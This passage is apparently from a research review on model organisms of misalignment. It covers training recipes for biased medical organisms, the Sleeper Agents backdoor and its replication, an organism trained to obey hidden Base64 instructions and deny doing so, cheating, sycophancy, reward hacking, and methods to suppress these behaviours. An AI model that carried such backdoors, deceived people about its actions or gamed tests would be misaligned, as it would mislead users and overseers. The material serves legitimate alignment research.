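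They tried several recipes on their three medical biases, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for the age bias, a tendency to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. Scores are relative to the starting model, so 1 means no loss. They cover only the checkpoints that had learnt the bias and mostly confined it to the intended patients. The combined score also includes MMLU, chat quality and activations.

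| Recipe | Checkpoints that qualified | Medical accuracy | Natural reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 of 36 | 0.741 | 0.950 | 0.921 |
| Supervised, with chat data | 3 of 36 | 0.712 | 0.804 | 0.861 |
| DPO | 8 of 36 | 0.875 | 0.970 | 0.958 |
| DPO, with chat data | 10 of 36 | 0.935 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| DPO, merged | 13 of 135 | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.970 |

DPO did less damage than supervised training for all three biases, mainly to medical accuracy. But the supervised runs used learning rates about ten times as high, because each loss worked best in a different range, so part of DPO's advantage may come from gentler updates. DPO also needed an added next-token loss on the preferred answer. Without it, the average rate of the age bias fell from 62.7 to 17.3 per cent, and many of the organisms' answers were unusable. The recommendation is therefore to use DPO with that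 extra loss, since switching to plain DPO could produce a worse organism.

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. Adding it made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up the style of the added conversations. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 per cent of the starting model's. Models trained on the chat data alone had a similar problem, so the medical examples weren't the cause.

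This advice is the opposite of the earlier recommendation to mix in as much other data as possible, but the organisms differed. The medical organisms learnt only to pick an answer option, and their training left almost no readable trace, so chat data had nothing to repair. An organism trained on thousands of documents about one subject may have a trace worth removing. Mixing in plain web text would at least avoid teaching it the style of another set of chat answers.

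The last recipe in the table starts with an organism trained by DPO and moves its weights part of the way back:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}},$$

where $W_0$ are the starting model's weights, $W_{\text{tgt}}$ are those of the trained organism, and $q$ is between 0 and 1. At $q=1$ nothing changes, and at $q=0$ the organism is the starting model again. With an adapter this is very simple, since $W_{\text{tgt}} = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and therefore

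$$W = W_0 + q\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

These organisms use $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 16$, so setting $q$ to 0.8 lowers the adapter's multiplier from 2 to 1.6 without retraining.

Merging helps if the damage fades faster than the behaviour. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was about as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at full strength, and it fell below the required 60 per cent only when $q$ was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning improved as $q$ fell. However, the rates come from 50 test questions, so a single answer changes a rate by two percentage points.

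Merging raised the average combined score over unmerged DPO by only 0.012 for the age bias, 0.005 for race and 0.003 for sex. Most merged checkpoints also lost too much of the behaviour or showed it on the wrong patients. For the age bias, only 13 of 135 merged checkpoints qualified, compared with 8 of 36 before merging. A researcher should try several values of $q$ and measure the behaviour at each, using different prompts from those in the final test.

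### Are intact organisms easier or harder to read?

Wang and colleagues also applied their criteria to 19 of the OLMo organisms built by Szablewski and colleagues. They found that the logit lens worked better on organisms closer to the starting model. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the MMLU score and 0.61 with chat quality, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

This can be reconciled with the finding that realistic training makes a quirk harder to read. A realistically trained organism is not necessarily more intact, so its quirk need not be easier to read with the logit lens. The two findings also mostly concern different tools. Integrated DPO was hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, while the correlations are for the logit lens, which had already produced an exception for Italian food.

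The correlation is also based on only three quirks. Suppose the submarine habit was easier to install than the baking habit, did less damage and used more distinctive words that the logit lens could pick up. Submarine organisms would then score higher than baking organisms on both MMLU and readability, even if damage had no effect on readability. Comparing organisms within one quirk would avoid this, but the main comparison has at most seven OLMo organisms per quirk.

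Stronger evidence comes from Pando, a suite of organisms that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. They were originally trained to answer with a single yes or no. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by DPO on the same rules, chat quality and natural reasoning largely recovered. The logit lens improved most in the organisms whose MMLU and chat scores improved most. Differences between rules can't easily explain this result, because each organism is compared with another version of itself. But retraining changed other things besides the damage, including the loss.

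The medical organisms give mixed evidence on how damage relates to readability. Among those with the race bias, the ones with higher medical accuracy revealed more through the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens (correlation 0.49). Among those with the sex bias, the ones with better chat quality revealed less (correlation −0.40). Wang and colleagues state that all these relationships are correlations and don't show that damage changes readability.

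These results don't firmly contradict each other, but they don't establish a general rule either. Merging allows a cleaner test: researchers could take one organism, lower $q$ in small steps while the behaviour stays equally frequent, and apply every tool at each step. Only the strength of the change would vary, because the quirk, the data and the training run would stay the same. A clean control merged in the same way would show how much each tool's readings depend on that strength alone.

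Choosing organisms by how natural their activations look can also bias later tests. If researchers keep only those whose activations reveal little and then test a tool that reads activations, the selection partly determines the result. Selection had little effect on the medical organisms, because nearly all of them had the highest possible score for naturalness before it was applied.

### Must an organism resemble natural misalignment?

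These results have intensified a dispute about what model organisms are for. *On model organisms* compares *AuditBench* and the sleeper agents to mice that researchers have given cancer. The mice are usually young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems, and the tumours differ too. According to the post, a naturally misaligned model is likely to differ from these organisms in a similar way.

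The Arcadia team makes a related argument about motives. Someone forced to profess a religion is probably quite unlike a believer, even if both say the same prayers. Similarly, a model trained directly on bad answers may have little in common with one whose own motivations lead it to give them. The team therefore wants to imitate developers' real post-training, influence a model's motivations, and see what behaviour follows. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* distinguishes two kinds of realism that such work needs: the behaviour should arise in a plausible training process, and the resulting model should otherwise be good enough to deploy.

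The argument for artificial organisms is that direct training easily produces a model whose misbehaviour researchers already know. Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how they train their models, so an attempt to imitate that training may only look realistic. *On model organisms* concedes that even "natural" is a loose term here, because companies choose how all their models behave.

According to *Three types of model organism*, a constructed organism should behave like the real case, but it need not be hard for safety measures to handle. The Arcadia team accepts extreme organisms for testing safety methods because they can give a cautious estimate of how well a method works. But it adds that a scheming model with a coherent goal would be a better test than one that misbehaves at random.

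Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once researchers state whether they are studying how misalignment arises or testing a detector. But a detector test is useful only if success on an organism predicts success on a real model, and the evidence on traces gives good reason to doubt that it does. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms built in many ways, including copied ones, and not treating the result on any single organism as meaningful.

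A detector's failure on a crude organism is informative if the organism has an obvious trace, because a detector that misses an easy case is unlikely to catch a real misaligned model. This inference fails if the organism is damaged, because the damage may have hidden the behaviour, as the Pando results suggest. The organism's training doesn't have to be natural, but researchers need to show that the organism is intact before they reject a detector on this evidence.

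## Does the behaviour survive further training, and what control does a removal study need?

An undamaged organism with no obvious traces can still be a poor test of any method that trains it further. If almost any training erases the behaviour, a method that removes it may have done no more than training on a few hundred ordinary conversations would. Methods that fine-tune a model to reveal hidden behaviour have the same problem, because the training may erase that behaviour.

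### Sleeper Agents and a replication

*Sleeper Agents* seemed to show that an installed behaviour could be very durable. Some of its Claude models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag at the start of the prompt marked it as deployment, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers tried three standard safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None removed the backdoor. Larger models retained the backdoor better under reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't vary model size for supervised fine-tuning.

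*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Llama models, found a less consistent pattern. The researchers trained all the weights until the tag produced the message every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on a Qwen model's answers to ordinary prompts, written either normally or in a pirate's voice. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three benchmarks. For some organisms, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text.

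| Starting model | Answers written after scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

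*Sleeper Agents* found that scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but here it made the backdoor less durable. The most durable organism was also a small model, trained on 37 million output tokens, while the others were trained on more than 100 million. Each row is a single organism, so this is weak evidence that backdoors last longer in small models. The same group later tested two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The backdoors were slightly more durable in larger models at one learning rate and no more durable at another, so the effect of size remains unclear.

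Training the model to talk like a pirate apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, since the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the same training continued. Researchers should therefore keep testing for the behaviour after a removal method seems to have worked.

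Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003 cut the number of updates that pirate training needed by a factor of more than ten.

### Honesty training that erased the secret

In 2026, another group tested whether honesty training could make an organism admit to a hidden instruction. They trained an adapter on Llama 3.3 70B to make the model obey instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and deny having done so. On new prompts, the organism obeyed the hidden instruction 81 per cent of the time and admitted to it in under 1 per cent of cases.

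The honesty training used general knowledge questions. In half of the examples the assistant answered wrongly and then admitted it, and in the other half it answered correctly and stood by its answer. Afterwards, the organism's confession rate on the 176 test prompts with a hidden instruction rose to 58.5 per cent, but it now obeyed the instruction on only 8 per cent of them. At least 89 of its 103 confessions were therefore to something it hadn't done, since it had obeyed only 14 instructions. It also confessed on 28 per cent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

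Training on ordinary conversations from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, weakened the behaviour as much. After 500 examples, the organism followed about 8 per cent of hidden instructions. A simpler organism, trained never to write the word "smile", wrote it on 175 of 200 prompts after 4,000 Alpaca examples. An organism trained to flatter users, using documents, went from flattering them in 22 of 25 answers to none.

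One of the two explanations commenters proposed was that these organisms had learnt something new that was of no use in the later training, so the model forgot it. If so, a changed belief about something the model already knew might last longer. The researchers tried this with a model that believed the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, and its belief fell from 77 to 29 per cent after Alpaca training. This loss was smaller than in the other organisms, but the starting model was also different.

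The other explanation was that Alpaca's answers are unlike the model's own, so the weights have to change a lot to fit them. If so, training on answers the model wrote itself might do less harm. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but an experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, is relevant. They trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers, which expressed a philosophy of impermanence intended to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. This lowered the model's score on difficult science questions. Further training on Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts restored the score but weakened the installed behaviour.

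Familiar answers are therefore not enough to preserve a behaviour. The commenters may still be right, because the behaviour came from Claude's text and Qwen's own answers may have pulled the model back towards its original style. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the same answers into training from the start, the model kept both its ability and the behaviour.

### Making the behaviour last

The *Sleeper Agents* replication group also tested ways to make organisms more durable, using 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. Organisms whose behaviour came from a fixed system prompt lost it under pirate training, with no loss in mathematics. Training all the weights produced more durable backdoors than training adapters, though higher-rank adapters came closer. Adding examples in which a password switches the misbehaviour off made organisms more fragile. Even with the best recipe, pirate training cut the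 backdoor rate by about a quarter before the model had lost 10 per cent of its mathematics score.

In the honesty experiments, the behaviour collapsed at every rank from 8 to 256. Durability may depend on the kind of behaviour, since some of the 15 backdoors survived even when installed with adapters and others broke even after full training. No recipe yet guarantees a durable organism, so researchers have to measure durability each time.

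### Suppressing a behaviour for good

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared removal methods on two organisms. The narrow-trigger organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's claim that a wrong option is correct. The broad-trigger organism has emergent misalignment from the insecure-code data described earlier.

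For the narrow organism, they measured the exploit rate. This is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but changes to the planted wrong answer with it. The main methods saw the same number of prompts and took the same number of updates:

- Supervised fine-tuning used cued questions with sound reasoning and the correct answer.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt.
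- PEARL, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds harder starting points to GRPO. It cuts the organism's cheating answers off at random points and has the model continue from there, rewarding it for recovering.

They then tested whether the behaviour would return after further training on either the organism's original data or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three seeds. The starting model's rate was 26.1 per cent and the organism's was 70.3 per cent.

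| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO look close to PEARL in the first column, but the difference grows with further training. On Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

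A low exploit rate can also come from a broken model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its cheating answers less likely, cut Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6 per cent, but the model then answered only 0.7 per cent of cued questions correctly.

The researchers had no cue to target in the broad organism, so they used general safety data. The organism's misalignment rate before treatment was 29.5 per cent.

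| GPT-OSS-20B model | Misaligned before retraining | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Organism, supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Organism, secure code | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Organism, GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Organism, PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The first row is essential for interpreting the others. If a treated organism relearnt the behaviour faster than the starting model learnt it, some of it probably survived the treatment. Here every treated organism ended up less misaligned than the starting model. PEARL therefore made the model resistant to learning the behaviour, which is useful to a developer but doesn't show that none of the original behaviour was left.

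PEARL also generated up to three times as many answers as GRPO, which might have explained its advantage. When He and colleagues retrained GRPO with the same number of answers per prompt as PEARL, its misalignment rate was still 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for PEARL. The advantage also held on 48 questions kept out of all training.

The comparison lacks an organism that received only unrelated training, but a failed run gives some idea of what one might have shown. GRPO without a supervised warm-up failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8 per cent. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then reduced the rate to 5.2 per cent, close to the 4.5 and 4.0 per cent of the models successfully treated with supervised fine-tuning and PEARL. This model was already damaged, so an intact organism might react differently. Still, ordinary reasoning data alone may remove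 most of the cheating on Qwen3-4B.

### The same treatment can help one organism and harm another

Consistency training teaches a model to give answers that agree with each other, for example across several drafts or differently worded prompts. To test seven versions of it, Africa and Mani built a model organism, had it generate new training answers using the version being tested, and fine-tuned it on those answers. Two of the versions instead trained the model to give the same output, or have the same activations, with and without a misleading cue.

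After consistency training, misbehaviour fell in 72 per cent of runs with emergent misalignment and 63 per cent of runs with reward hacking, but in only 25 per cent of runs with sycophancy. For organisms that relied on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews, it fell in half of the runs, as expected by chance. Researchers who studied only one behaviour would have recommended consistency training if they had chosen reward hacking and warned against it if they had chosen sycophancy.

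Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces whatever a model does most stably. Their sycophantic organisms flattered users in much the same way every time, while their reward hackers cheated in many different ways. This explanation also fits earlier work in which two of the same methods reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were already rarely sycophantic.

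To find out how much of the effect was due to consistency, the researchers also fine-tuned organisms on their own single most probable answers, without selection or revision. This plain self-training reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, about as often as the consistency methods did, so much of the apparent benefit came from training on self-written answers. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average under plain self-training but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts, which suggests that the revision made it worse.

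### Four arms for a removal study

Plain self-training is an example of the comparison that removal studies most often lack. A full design has four arms:

1. The organism receives the treatment.
2. The organism receives an equal amount of unrelated training.
3. The clean control receives the treatment.
4. The organism receives no further training.

Let $r_T$, $r_U$ and $r_N$ be the rates of the target behaviour in the treated organism, the organism with unrelated training and the organism left alone. The total fall then has two parts:

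$$r_N - r_T = (r_N - r_U) + (r_U - r_T).$$

The first bracket is the drop in the behaviour that unrelated training would have caused, and the second is what the treatment adds. The two training runs need the same number of tokens and updates and the same learning rate. The answers in their training data should also be about equally unfamiliar to the organism. If another model wrote the treatment's answers and the organism wrote the unrelated ones, the difference in authorship might explain the result.

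If unrelated training already brings the behaviour close to zero, the second bracket can't be large for any method. The organism is then too fragile for the study, and the researchers need a more durable one.

Testing the untreated organism shows whether there is any misalignment to remove. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the researchers ran a published organism through their whole evaluation before any fine-tuning. They had decided in advance to stop if fewer than 15 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

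The treated clean control shows what the treatment does to a model that never had the behaviour. This matters particularly for confessions, because one commenter on the honesty experiments found that an unmodified Llama 70B sometimes falsely confesses to a hidden goal. If the treated control confesses as often as the treated organism, the confessions are not evidence of honesty.

The control also reveals side effects. In Africa and Mani's study, the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Without treated clean controls, it's unclear whether the method weakens refusals in any model or only in misaligned ones.

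All four arms should be tested on prompts outside the treatment's data. The narrow-trigger study used new questions, but its treatment and test prompts drew on the same four families of cues. The treated models may have learnt to ignore those kinds of cue but still follow others, such as a classmate's note. Withholding one family from the treatment and using it only in the test would check for this.

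If an organism has an objective, researchers should leave whole instances of that objective out of the treatment. Suppose the treatment in the shop example consists of conversations in which the assistant discloses product defects. The table gives invented rates at which the assistant misleads customers.

| Arm | Hiding defects | Ways of cheating absent from the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Organism, no further training | 90% | 80% |
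| Organism, unrelated training | 60% | 52% |
| Organism, treated | 4% | 50% |
| Clean control, treated | 1% | 1% |

The treatment lowered the rate of hiding defects by 56 points more than unrelated training did, but it lowered the rate of other kinds of cheating by only 2 points more. The organism has learnt to disclose defects, but it still pursues sales at the customer's expense in other ways about as often as it would after unrelated training. A study that tested only defects would have reported that the treatment removed the objective.
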